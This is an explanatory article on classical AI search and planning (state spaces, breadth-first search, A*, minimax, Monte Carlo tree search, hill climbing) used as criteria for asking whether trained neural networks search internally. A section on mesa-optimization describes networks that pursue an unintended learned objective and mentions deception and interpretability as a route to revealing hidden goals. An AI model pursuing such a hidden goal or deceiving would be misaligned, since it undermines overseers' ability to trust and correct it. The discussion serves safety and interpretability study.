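# Classical AI definitions of search and planning as criteria for interpreting neural networks

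## What does it mean to ask whether a neural network searches?

Search is one of the oldest methods in artificial intelligence. A search program solves a problem by generating possible courses of action, working out where they lead and choosing among them. Route planners and traditional chess engines work this way, and anyone who reads their code can point to the lines that do the searching. A neural network has no such lines. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers design the training process that produces a network's abilities, but in almost all cases don't understand the mechanisms behind them. Yet some trained networks play strong chess, solve box-pushing puzzles and find paths through graphs, tasks that programmers used to give to search programs. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether these networks have learned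 to search, and what they would have to find inside one to know.

### Layers, weights and serial steps

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs score well on some objective. To process an input, such as a chess position, the network encodes it as a list of numbers and passes the list through a sequence of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives, and passes on the results, which are called activations. Only the activations change from one input to the next. So if a network considers a particular move on a particular board, the activations must contain a trace of that move, and the weights must encode the procedure that produced it.

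Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens (pieces of text, or patches of an image) and keeps a running list of activations for each one, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

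Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that the layer receives. The attention component, Attn, mostly moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's activations separately. Since every component only adds to the stream, the activations at any depth are the sum of the encoded input and the outputs of all earlier components.

Depth matters for search because the steps of a search must happen in order. A chess program cannot examine the opponent's reply to a move before it has worked out the position after that move. In an example from *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a transformer with 96 layers performs 96 sequential steps in one pass and then must produce its output. Each of those layers also has its own weights. In the notation of *Random Recursive Models* (2026), a four-layer network of this kind computes $f_4 \circ f_3 \circ f_2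 \circ f_1$, four different functions in a fixed order, whereas a recurrent network applies one function repeatedly by feeding its activations back into itself. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network on a box-pushing puzzle. The network has three layers and runs them three times per move, which makes nine layers of sequential computation. It also carries its activations over to the next move, so it can continue where it left off.

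NicholasKees and janus (2022) argued in *Searching for Search* that a transformer cannot run an algorithm that needs more serial steps than the model has layers, however simple the algorithm is to describe. They also argued that if a search uses a subroutine repeatedly, such as a function that scores positions, training has to build a separate copy of it at every depth where the search needs it.

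The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Running a recurrent network for $t$ steps is equivalent to running a feed-forward network, one without loops, whose successive layers share the same weights; *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) reproduces the standard diagram of this unrolling. "Looped" transformers are designed to reuse their layers. A language model that writes out its reasoning also runs a new pass for every token, and *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that $T$ written steps let a transformer of constant depth simulate any circuit of $T$ logic gates. So the cap applies to a single pass, not to everything a model can do over a long written answer.

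### How researchers look inside

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, label each record with the property of interest (say, whether the white king is in check) and fit the classifier to the labels. A linear probe computes little more than a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers choose such a simple probe because a powerful one might compute the property itself instead of finding it in the activations. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, which is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. If the difference is small, the first probe's success may be due more to its own capacity than to anything in the network.

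Other methods, called interventions, change the network and observe the effect. Ablation removes a component's activations, for instance by setting them to zero. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher copies activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. This test identifies the components responsible for the difference between the two prompts, but not those responsible for what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activations, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often obtain $v$ by subtracting the average activations under one behaviour from the average under another.

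A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later computation, or the probe may be detecting something correlated with its target. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero, which might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board.

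Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a small 12-layer vision transformer that they trained to count black shapes in synthetic images. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the tokens of individual shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same tokens, but patching one shape's activations from an image with two shapes into the matching place in an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. A researcher who relied only on the probes would have looked for the counting mechanism in the wrong layers.

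The same caution applies to apparent foresight. Suppose a probe can decode, from a language model's activations, an event that will occur several sentences later. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model may be anticipating the event without planning for it, or that the information may simply help it produce the current word.

Interventions give better evidence, but their results can still be ambiguous. If a researcher erases some information and the behaviour survives, the network may hold a second copy of that information or reach the same result another way. If steering works, the added vector may have acted through a pathway the network does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a successful steering experiment as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

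### Two programs, one move

Two programs receive the same chess position and play the same rook sacrifice. One finds the position in a stored table and plays the move listed beside it. The other works out the position after each legal move, then the positions after the opponent's possible replies, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move with the best prospects. Chess programmers call this second procedure tree search, because the continuations branch out from the current position. An observer who sees only this move can't tell which program played it. The searching program can be far shorter than the table but takes longer to run, and it can still choose a move when the table lacks the position.

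A trained network need not resemble either program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-layer transformer to estimate the chance of winning after a given move in a given position. It learned from about 15 billion such estimates by Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses tree search. To choose a move, the system queries the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles.

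A stored table cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared there. Ruoss and colleagues describe their system as playing without explicit search. That is accurate for the program around the network, which never looks past the current move, but it doesn't settle what happens within the 16 layers. They might hold an enormous collection of rules of thumb or carry out some compressed examination of continuations, and the rating is compatible with both.

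### Three readings of "it searches"

"This network searches" can be a claim about the task the network performs. Chess is a search problem in the sense that one can describe it by positions, legal moves and a goal, and solve it, given enough time, by exploring sequences of moves. In this sense, the claim is true of any competent chess player, including the program with the table, and gives no information about how the player chooses moves.

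It can also be a claim about the algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues define a search algorithm as one that considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. They distinguish this from having a plan, which is a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take. A network could arrive at a plan by habit, without comparing it with an alternative, so evidence that a network represents its future moves is not yet evidence that it searched for them.

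Finally, it can be a claim that the pieces of the algorithm appear as separate parts inside the network, so that a researcher could identify one set of activations as a candidate position and another as its score. This is stronger than the claim about the algorithm, because a network could in principle carry out every step of a search without any component that corresponds to a single step. Individual units commonly respond to several unrelated things, and networks tend to use distributed representations, in which one item is spread over many units and each unit helps to encode many items.

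Evidence for one of these claims only partly supports the others. Good play shows that the network can do the task, but little else. Researchers can strongly support the claim about the algorithm by finding the parts of a search in the network and intervening to show that the network uses them as a search would. Failing to find those parts is much weaker evidence against the claim. NicholasKees and janus describe how an experimenter may set out to test whether a network proposes candidate solutions, but end up testing whether it proposes them in a format that a linear probe can read. A negative result then does little to weaken the original hypothesis.

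### Why the question became pressing

Much of the current interest goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented in the system. Whether a system meets this definition depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't run an algorithm to do so. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs and chose the cap.

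Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues asked what follows if training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, which they named a mesa-optimizer. Such a network would pursue an objective that no programmer wrote down and that might differ from the one used in training. In their example, a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may competently head for the red objects.

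They also gave a reason to expect training to favour search. Measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, and suppose that the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a network that applies $x$ bits of its own whenever it runs, and spread the rest over the $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

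$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so in a sufficiently varied world a network that does its own searching is the better choice. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also made a more specific prediction that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally. Ruoss and colleagues have since trained a network that plays well under roughly those conditions, but its playing strength cannot confirm a prediction about which algorithm it uses.

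Finding a search process appeals to safety researchers because it might reveal the goal the search serves, which may be much harder to infer from behaviour. *Searching for Searching for Search* expresses this hope and a more ambitious one, that the search could be given a new goal while keeping the network's abilities. It also argues that proving the absence of search would be welcome, because a network that cannot search generalizes less well and is therefore less likely to deceive.

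To judge whether a neural network searches, we need to know what counts as search. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, which would make it hard to judge whether a given model was one. In a footnote, they left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives that worried them. Three years later, NicholasKees and janus argued that defining optimization as internal search helps only if one can say what search is, and concluded that "we don't even know what 'search' is". Most people would agree that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, searches, but they disagree about natural selection and about gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Defining optimization by its effect, as a process that reliably narrows many starting points down to a few end points, is too broad. An image classifier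 also does this, layer by layer, as it turns a noisy picture into a single label, and hardly anyone has classifiers in mind when they worry about mesa-optimizers.

Others objected that the 2019 definition was too strict. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* points out that most human optimization is implicit, even though humans were supposed to be the standard example. It also describes a network that heads for the nearest key because keys were correlated with reward in training. Such a network can end up with the wrong goal without running anything one would call a search, so finding no search would not by itself show that a network is safe. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* adds an intermediate case, the quick judgement of an experienced game player. Years of explicit tree search have shaped this judgement, but using it involves little or no search. If trained networks are similar, as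 the post suggests, whether they search will depend on which parts of a search algorithm the definition requires.

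## How did classical AI define search?

Classical AI defined search by describing a kind of problem, the state space, and then a family of algorithms for solving problems of that kind. The search happens inside the agent. The algorithm explores a representation of the world, and can find a whole sequence of actions before the agent performs any of them. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, contrasts this kind of search with hunting for lost keys by lifting up cushions.

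### The state space

Helmert (2026), in *B1. State-Space Search*, a lecture from an introductory AI course at the University of Basel, defines a state space as a tuple of six items:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathit{cost}, T, s_I, \mathcal{S}_G \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is a finite set of states, each a complete description of a situation. $\mathcal{A}$ is a finite set of actions, which older texts call operators, and $\mathit{cost}$ assigns each action a cost of zero or more. The transition relation $T$ is a set of triples $\langle s, a, s' \rangle$, each of which means that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. An action $a$ is applicable in $s$ if $T$ contains such a triple. No action may lead from one state to two different states, so $T$ works as a transition model that determines the result of each applicable action in a state. $s_I$ is the initial state, and $\mathcal{S}_G$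 is the set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from $s_I$ to a goal state, and an optimal solution is one with the lowest total cost.

Helmert's running example has ten states, the digits 0 to 9. There are two actions, adding 1 and squaring, and both keep only the last digit of the result. The initial state is 1, the goal states are 6 and 7, and every action has a cost of 1. Adding 1 gives 2, squaring gives 4, and squaring again gives 16, which is reduced to 6. This solution has a total cost of 3, the lowest possible.

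The definition assumes a single agent that always knows the current state, a world that only the agent changes, and actions whose outcomes are certain. Textbooks later relax each of these assumptions.

The tuple describes only the task, so it fits both a program that has memorized the answer "add, square, square" and one that searches for it.

A search program does not need the whole state space in memory. Chess, for example, has roughly $10^{40}$ reachable positions, far too many to store. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968), which introduced A*, assumes that a program starts with only a source node and a successor operator. The operator takes a node and returns all the nodes one step away, with the cost of reaching each. Applying it to a node is called expanding the node. The program builds only the parts of the graph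 it visits.

### The frontier algorithm

A search program keeps its records in nodes. A node, as Helmert explains in *B4. State-Space Search* (2026), stores a state, the parent node it came from, the action that led there and the cost of the path so far. The frontier, also called the open list, holds the nodes that the search has generated but not yet expanded. Poole and Mackworth's *A Generic Searching Algorithm* gives a procedure that covers most of the classical methods. In terms of nodes, it runs as follows:

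1. Create a node for the initial state and put it on the frontier.
2. If the frontier is empty, stop and report that there is no solution.
3. Remove one node from the frontier.
4. If its state is a goal, follow the parent links back to the start and return the path.
5. Otherwise, expand the node, add a new node to the frontier for each successor, and go back to step 2.

Consider a directed graph with six nodes and the edges S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D and D→G. The search starts at S, the goal is G, and every edge costs 1. Breadth-first search always removes the node that has been on the frontier longest. If it adds successors in alphabetical order, it proceeds like this:

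| Node removed | Nodes added | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | S | S |
| S | A, B | A, B |
| A | C | B, C |
| B | D | C, D |
| C | none | D |
| D | G | G |
| G (goal) | none | empty |

The search expands S, A, B, C and D, in that order. When it removes G, the parent links lead from G to D to B to S, which gives the path S-B-D-G.

After the algorithm expands B, the frontier contains C and D, the ends of two competing paths, S-A-C and S-B-D. The algorithm has no basis yet for preferring either path. A program that had only stored the route S-B-D-G would have a plan, but it would never represent C.

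Each node in this graph can be reached in only one way, so the search never meets the same state twice. The digit problem is less convenient. Squaring 1 gives 1 again, and a program that treats every arrival as new can go on adding nodes for the digit 1 forever. Helmert (2025), in *B5. State-Space Search*, separates tree search, which tolerates such duplicates, from graph search, which eliminates them. Graph search does this with a closed list, a record of the states it has already expanded. (In this usage, "tree search" is not specific to games.)

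Step 4 tests a node when the search removes it from the frontier, not when the search first generates it. Poole and Mackworth give two reasons for waiting: the test may take a lot of computation, and the edge to the goal may have a high cost, so that a lower-cost path is still on the frontier. Breadth-first search can safely test nodes as it generates them, because the first goal node it generates is also the first it would remove. On the six-node graph, it would then stop as soon as expanding D generated G.

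### Changing the order of removal

Step 3 does not specify which node to remove, and most of the famous algorithms differ only in how they choose it. The pseudocode in the University of Puget Sound's *Graph Search Algorithm* takes the frontier as an input. The frontier can be a queue, a stack or a priority queue, and the rest of the code stays the same.

Removing the oldest node first, with a queue, produces breadth-first search. Removing the newest first, with a stack, produces depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying another. On the six-node graph, depth-first search expands S and adds A and then B. Because B is newest, the search expands B next, then D, and then removes G. It expands three nodes, compared with five for breadth-first search. This was luck, because if it had added B before A, it would have followed the dead end to C first and expanded all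 five.

A priority queue releases the node with the best score. Seipp (2022), in *State-Space Search*, defines best-first search as a search that uses an evaluation function $f$ and always expands a node with the lowest $f(n)$. Two quantities usually go into $f$. The first, $g(n)$, is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to $n$. The second, $h(n)$, is a heuristic, an estimate of the cost that remains from $n$ to the goal. Lecture slides from Birzeit University's *Informed Search* (2026) set out the resulting family:

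- $f(n) = g(n)$ gives uniform-cost search, which considers only the past.
- $f(n) = h(n)$ gives greedy best-first search, which considers only the estimated future.
- $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$ gives A*, which estimates the cost of the whole path through $n$.

To see the difference, suppose the six nodes are towns, each edge is a road one unit long, and $h$ is the straight-line distance to G. Town A is close to G, but its only road leads away from G, to C.

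| Node | $g$ | $h$ | $f = g + h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Greedy search expands S and then A, because A has the smallest estimated distance to the goal. That puts B and C on the frontier. C has the smaller estimate, so greedy search expands it next, finds nothing there, and only then expands B and D. A* also starts with S and A, but it adds the distance already travelled to each estimate. The total is 3 for B and 3.5 for C, so A* expands B next, then D and G, and never expands C.

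On larger problems, greedy search can get stuck in a loop. In an example from Schmidt-Thieme (2012), *Artificial Intelligence*, a greedy search for a route to Oradea on a road map of Romania goes back and forth between Iasi and Neamt forever unless the program checks for repeated states. Even with that check, greedy search may return a path that is longer than necessary.

### What Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved

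In Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's view, work on search before 1968 followed two separate traditions. Mathematicians had algorithms guaranteed to find an optimal path but paid little attention to how long they took. AI programmers used knowledge of the problem to save time but generally could not guarantee an optimal path. A* combined the two approaches, with all the knowledge of the problem contained in $h$.

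The first theorem is that A* returns a cheapest path if $h(n)$ never exceeds the true remaining cost. The proof assumes that every edge costs at least some fixed positive amount. Suppose that A* were about to stop at a goal with a path of cost 12 when a path of cost 10 exists. Some node $n'$ on the cheaper path must still be on the frontier, with its correct cost $g(n')$ already known. Since $h$ never overestimates, $f(n')$ is at most 10. A* always removes the node with the lowest $f$ from the frontier, so it would remove $n'$ before a goal with $f = 12$ and can't stop with the path of cost 12. Straight-line distance never overestimates, because no road between two towns is shorter than the straight line between them.

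The second theorem concerns effort and needs a further condition, consistency. Write $k(m,n)$ for the cost of the cheapest path from $m$ to $n$. The heuristic is consistent if, for all nodes $m$ and $n$,

$$h(m) \le k(m,n) + h(n).$$

In words, the estimate at $m$ must not exceed the cost of going to $n$ plus the estimate at $n$. With a consistent heuristic, A* never has to expand a node twice. Apart from some ties in $f$, it also expands no more nodes than any other algorithm that guarantees a lowest-cost path and has no better information. If such an algorithm skipped a node that A* expands, it could not rule out a lower-cost path through that node, so its guarantee would fail on some graph.

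If $h$ is zero everywhere and all edges have the same length, A* becomes breadth-first search, which uses no information about where the goal is. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also described deliberately giving up the guarantee of finding a shortest path. If a town lies $x$ units east and $y$ units north of the goal, then $x + y$ may overestimate the distance by road, but a search that uses it will often expand fewer nodes and usually still find the shortest route. Such a program is still searching, so a network that sometimes returns a suboptimal path could be running something very like A* with an imperfect heuristic.

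In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) described control more broadly. They wrote that the basic question in serial search is always "what shall be done next?" This question has two components: which node to continue from, and which direction to take from it. The frontier algorithm chooses only the node, since it generates every successor of whatever it expands. Means-ends analysis chooses the direction, selecting an action because it reduces a difference between the current state and the goal. Both ideas were part of a larger claim, the Heuristic Search Hypothesis, that intelligent systems solve problems by this kind of search.

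A search can also run backwards from the goal. On the six-node graph, it would expand G, D and B and arrive at S without reaching the dead end, because only one edge leads into each of these nodes. According to the course notes *Search Algorithms*, the items in a backward search for a planning problem are usually sets of states rather than single states. Each set is described by subgoals, such as "the door is open and the robot has the key". A researcher who looked only for complete future states inside such a program would miss these subgoals.

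### Search against an opponent

A player in a game needs a strategy, which assigns a move to every position where it is that player's turn. A path to a winning position is not enough, because the opponent chooses half of the moves. In *G2. Board Games*, Helmert (2026) adapts the state space to games by replacing states with positions and actions with moves. Terminal positions, where the game ends, replace goal states, and each has a numerical utility, such as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Another function specifies whose turn it is. By convention, the players are called MAX, who tries to maximize utility, and MIN, who tries to minimize it.

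Minimax search explores the tree of possible continuations depth-first and passes values back up from the ends of the game. The value of a position $p$, where $p'$ ranges over the positions one move later, is

$$v(p) = \begin{cases} \text{utility}(p) & \text{if the game is over,} \\ \max_{p'} v(p') & \text{if MAX is to move,} \\ \min_{p'} v(p') & \text{if MIN is to move.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose MAX can move left or right, and MIN then has two replies. If MAX moves left, the replies lead to utilities of 3 and 5. MIN would choose 3, so moving left is worth 3. If MAX moves right, the replies lead to 2 and 9. MIN would choose 2, so moving right is worth 2. MAX therefore moves left, which guarantees a utility of at least 3.

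Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision with less work. Once the program finds that the left move is worth 3 and that one reply on the right leads to 2, it doesn't need to examine the other reply. MIN can already hold the right side to 2 or less, so MAX will not choose it. To apply this throughout the tree, the program keeps track of two numbers as it moves down. Alpha is the highest value MAX can already secure elsewhere, and beta is the lowest value MIN can already hold MAX to. When alpha is at least as large as beta, the program skips the rest of that branch.

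How much alpha-beta saves depends on how early it examines good moves. If $b$ is the number of moves in each position and $d$ is the depth of the tree, minimax takes on the order of $b^d$ steps. Helmert (2026), in *G4. Board Games*, gives $b^{d/2}$ for alpha-beta with a perfect ordering of moves and $b^{3d/4}$ with a random ordering. With a perfect ordering, a program can search twice as deep as minimax in the same time.

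That is still infeasible for a complete game of chess. With 35 moves per position and 50 moves by each player, the tree has about $10^{154}$ positions. Chess programs therefore stop at some depth and apply an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is without looking further. The guarantee against every opponent then holds only as far as the estimates are right. In 1976 Newell and Simon thought brute-force search was an unpromising route to good chess. They noted that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while programs might generate a million. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. According to *G1. Board Games* (Helmert, 2026), it used specialized chips, a database of opening moves and alpha-beta search with extensions.

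Newell and Simon also wrote that the purpose of search in chess is to evaluate proposed solutions, not to generate them, a distinction that matters for interpreting networks. The search in the six-node graph has to construct the answer S-B-D-G, but a chess program can list the possible answers, the legal moves, before it searches. It searches the tree to get a better idea of their value. In Helmert's minimax pseudocode, each call returns a value and a best move, but the call for the parent position uses only the value and discards the move. When the search finishes, the program has its next move and a score but no plan, because it has kept no record of how it expects the game to continue.

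### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta search works through the tree systematically. Monte Carlo tree search samples it, by playing simulated games and averaging their results. Helmert (2026), in *G6. Board Games*, describes a tree that starts with only the current position and grows by at most one node per simulation. Each node stores a position, its successors, an estimate of its utility $\hat{v}$ and a count $N$ of the times the search has visited it. Every round has four phases:

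1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program follows a rule called the tree policy down the tree until it comes to a node that still lacks a successor, or to the end of a game.
2. **Expansion.** It adds one of the missing successors to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** From there it plays the game to its end with a simple default policy, without adding any more nodes.
4. **Backpropagation.** It returns along the path it took, adds 1 to each node's count and moves each estimate towards the result $u$ of the simulated game:

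$$\hat{v} \leftarrow \hat{v} + \frac{u - \hat{v}}{N}$$

This backpropagation is unrelated to the neural network training procedure of the same name. In Helmert's example, a simulated game ends with a utility of 39. One node on the path had an estimate of 18 after two visits, so its count rises to 3 and its estimate to $18 + (39 - 18)/3 = 25$. The root's estimate, which was 11 after 13 visits, rises only to 13. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

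The tree policy has to balance revisiting moves that have done well with trying moves the program knows little about. *Playing Games* (Strass, 2026) calls these exploitation and exploration.

Monte Carlo tree search has no closed list and, as Helmert notes, no explicit open list. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) nevertheless classes it as a best-first search guided by the results of simulations. These descriptions are compatible because the positions still to be explored are those just beyond the edge of the tree, and the program finds one by walking down from the root each time instead of taking it from a list. Depth-first programs such as minimax often have no separate frontier either, because the chain of unfinished function calls keeps track of what remains to be explored. So even in hand-written programs, the frontier is sometimes implicit in other data structures.

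### What the templates require

Taken together, the algorithms commit a system to six things:

1. **Discrete states.** The system represents situations as separate items. In a backward search, an item may stand for a whole set of situations.
2. **Applicable operators.** For any state it reaches, the system can determine which actions are possible there.
3. **A transition model.** It can compute the state that an action would produce without performing the action.
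4. **A goal test or an evaluation.** Path-finding needs a test that recognizes a goal. Games need utilities, or estimates of them, that the system can compare and pass back up the tree.
5. **A frontier or a tree.** The system keeps track of alternatives it has not yet explored, in a list or in some less direct form.
6. **A control rule.** Something determines what to do next, such as taking the oldest node, the node with the lowest $f$ or the move that the tree policy selects.

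In return, a programmer gets guarantees, each of which depends on particular items in the list. A search is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists and stops when there is none. Breadth-first search with a closed list is complete. Without the closed list, it will still find any solution that exists, but it may run forever when there is none. Completeness also depends on the frontier. If a program exploring the six-node graph dropped B from the frontier while expanding A, it would reach C, find the frontier empty and wrongly report that G cannot be reached.

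Optimality, the guarantee of finding a lowest-cost solution, depends mostly on the control rule. Breadth-first search is optimal when all actions cost the same, and A* is optimal when its heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. For games, minimax offers a similar guarantee that its strategy is best against perfect play. Monte Carlo tree search relies on averages of sampled games, so the move it chooses after a limited number of simulations is not guaranteed to be optimal.

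The cost of a search is also predictable. If each state has up to $b$ successors and the shortest solution has $d$ steps, breadth-first search generates at most

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$$

nodes, and it needs memory of the same order. Helmert (2026), in *B6. State-Space Search*, works this out for Rubik's cube, with about 13 successors per state and a program that handles 100,000 nodes per second. Looking 8 moves ahead takes 147 minutes and 26 gigabytes. Looking 18 moves ahead, a typical solution length, takes 38 million years.

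This growth gives a rough way to reason about a network without looking inside it. A transformer passes an easy cube and a hard one through the same number of layers. If a single pass could solve cubes that need 18 moves, the network could not be using breadth-first search. It would need either a heuristic good enough to ignore nearly all of the tree or a method that doesn't explore a tree.

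## Which parts of the classical definition are essential?

Many methods that AI researchers call search or planning lack at least one of the six items on this list. Some keep no frontier, others build no tree, and one of Newell and Simon's examples never has more than one option to consider. A network that lacks one of the items may therefore still be searching, depending on which one it lacks.

### A test and a generator

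In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon stated the Heuristic Search Hypothesis as a law about physical symbol systems. These are machines that store structures built of symbols and run processes that create, modify and destroy them. Computers are one example, and Newell and Simon thought human beings were another. According to the hypothesis, such a system represents solutions as symbol structures and solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure".

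They meant this as an empirical claim and compared laws of this kind to the germ theory of disease. Doctors use germ theory to look for a particular kind of cause, though they may not find one in every illness. Someone studying a neural network can likewise use the hypothesis to decide what to look for, without assuming it will be there.

Newell and Simon's definition of a problem requires only a test that recognizes solutions and a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test. They offered this as an answer to the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for something they don't yet know, or recognize it when they find it. A solver can have the test without having any solution. In chess, for instance, it is easy to check whether a position is checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so players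 have to generate moves and evaluate them.

A generator needs states and operators when it produces candidates by altering earlier ones. The states form a problem space, Newell and Simon's term for the set of symbol structures that can represent the problem's situations, and the operators are processes that turn one situation into another. The definition doesn't include a frontier or a tree, or require the generator to produce candidates one at a time.

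### Why classical search was serial

The idea that search examines one node at a time came from a separate argument about resources. Newell and Simon thought that theorists could usually treat a machine as serial if it can do only a little work in any short interval. They could conceive of a system that examines every node at one level of an exponentially growing tree in parallel and moves down at a constant rate, but they set such systems aside because no real computer or person had the resources.

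Their own survey of the field included a partly parallel program, the speech-understanding system Hearsay. It searched for the sounds, words, grammar and meaning of an utterance at the same time. Each search posted its findings on a shared "blackboard", where the others could use them to rule out hypotheses.

A neural network does a lot of work in parallel within each layer but has few layers, so the argument for seriality doesn't apply unchanged. The exponential growth of the search tree is still a problem, because a layer of fixed width might have room for a whole level of a small tree, but not for all the positions many moves into a game of chess.

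### Search with nothing to choose between

Newell and Simon's simplest example of search is solving a linear equation such as $5X + 2 = 3X + 10$. A crude program could generate numbers and test each one by substitution. A better one compares the equation with the form that a solution must have, $X$ equal to some number, and removes the differences:

$$5X + 2 = 3X + 10 \;\rightarrow\; 2X + 2 = 10 \;\rightarrow\; 2X = 8 \;\rightarrow\; X = 4$$

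Each equation is a state, and each algebraic step is an operator. But the program generates only one successor at each point, so the tree has a branching factor of one. Part of the test is built into the generator, because every step it generates preserves the solution. Newell and Simon admitted this might seem an "unusual, even pathological, example of search". They included it because they didn't think the amount of search measured a solver's intelligence. In their view, a problem is difficult if a solver *without* the relevant knowledge would have to search a lot.

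The definition that Taufeeque and colleagues used for the Sokoban network excludes this example, because it requires a search to consider many plans and pick the best. A network that reaches an answer through a fixed chain of goal-directed steps would count as searching under the other definition but not under theirs. No experiment on the network could settle whether search has to involve a comparison.

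### Knowledge that replaces search

A solver can also avoid searching by recognizing the situation. Newell and Simon reported research suggesting that a chess master has to store about 50,000 patterns of pieces, along with the moves that suit them. A rare pattern can carry so much information that recognizing it replaces a search. Yet grandmasters still explore some branches, and recognition helps them choose which ones. Finding pattern detectors in a chess network is therefore weak evidence about whether it searches, because players that search and players that rely on recognition alone would both have them.

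A better problem space sometimes makes search unnecessary. Suppose a checkerboard is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 tiles that each cover two adjacent squares. A program could try every arrangement, but there are an enormous number of them. Someone who notices that the missing squares have the same colour can solve the problem without trying any. There are 32 squares of one colour left and 30 of the other, and every tile covers one of each, so no arrangement can work. Newell and Simon wondered whether changing the problem space in this way avoids search or only moves it from the space of arrangements to the space of possible representations.

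In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed what a programmer had to supply before the General Problem Solver, a program that he and Newell had developed in the late 1950s, could start: a test for solutions, terms for describing states, operators with the conditions for applying them, and information about which operators reduce which differences. These inputs include much of the classical checklist. Simon argued that problems rarely arrive with this structure, and that much of the effort of solving them goes into providing it. A solver may also change the problem space while working on a problem. A person looking for a proof in formal logic might switch from applying rules of inference to drawing up a truth table.

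Researchers do not give a trained network a set of states and operators, so if it has a problem space, that space may differ from the one they would write down. Similarly, someone who had listed only arrangements of tiles would not be prepared for an argument about colours.

### Hill climbing keeps one state

Hill climbing is a standard search method that has no frontier. In the version described in Simon Fraser University's *Notes on Chapter 4*, the program generates the successors of its current state and moves to the one with the highest value. If none is better than the current state, it stops. According to Saylor Academy's *Iterative Improvement Algorithms and Hill-Climbing*, the method saves memory because it keeps no search tree. According to Matuszek's lecture slides, *Local Search*, a single current node is enough when the path to the goal doesn't matter. For example, when placing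 eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, only the final arrangement matters.

Hill climbing fails on the six-node graph from the previous section when it scores each node by straight-line distance to G, with smaller distances counting as better. It starts at S, which is 2 units from G, compares A at 1 with B at 2, and moves to A. The only road from A leads to C, at 1.5, which is worse, so the program stops at A. The successful route began at B, but the program kept no record of B after choosing A, so it can't go back and try B as a search with a frontier could.

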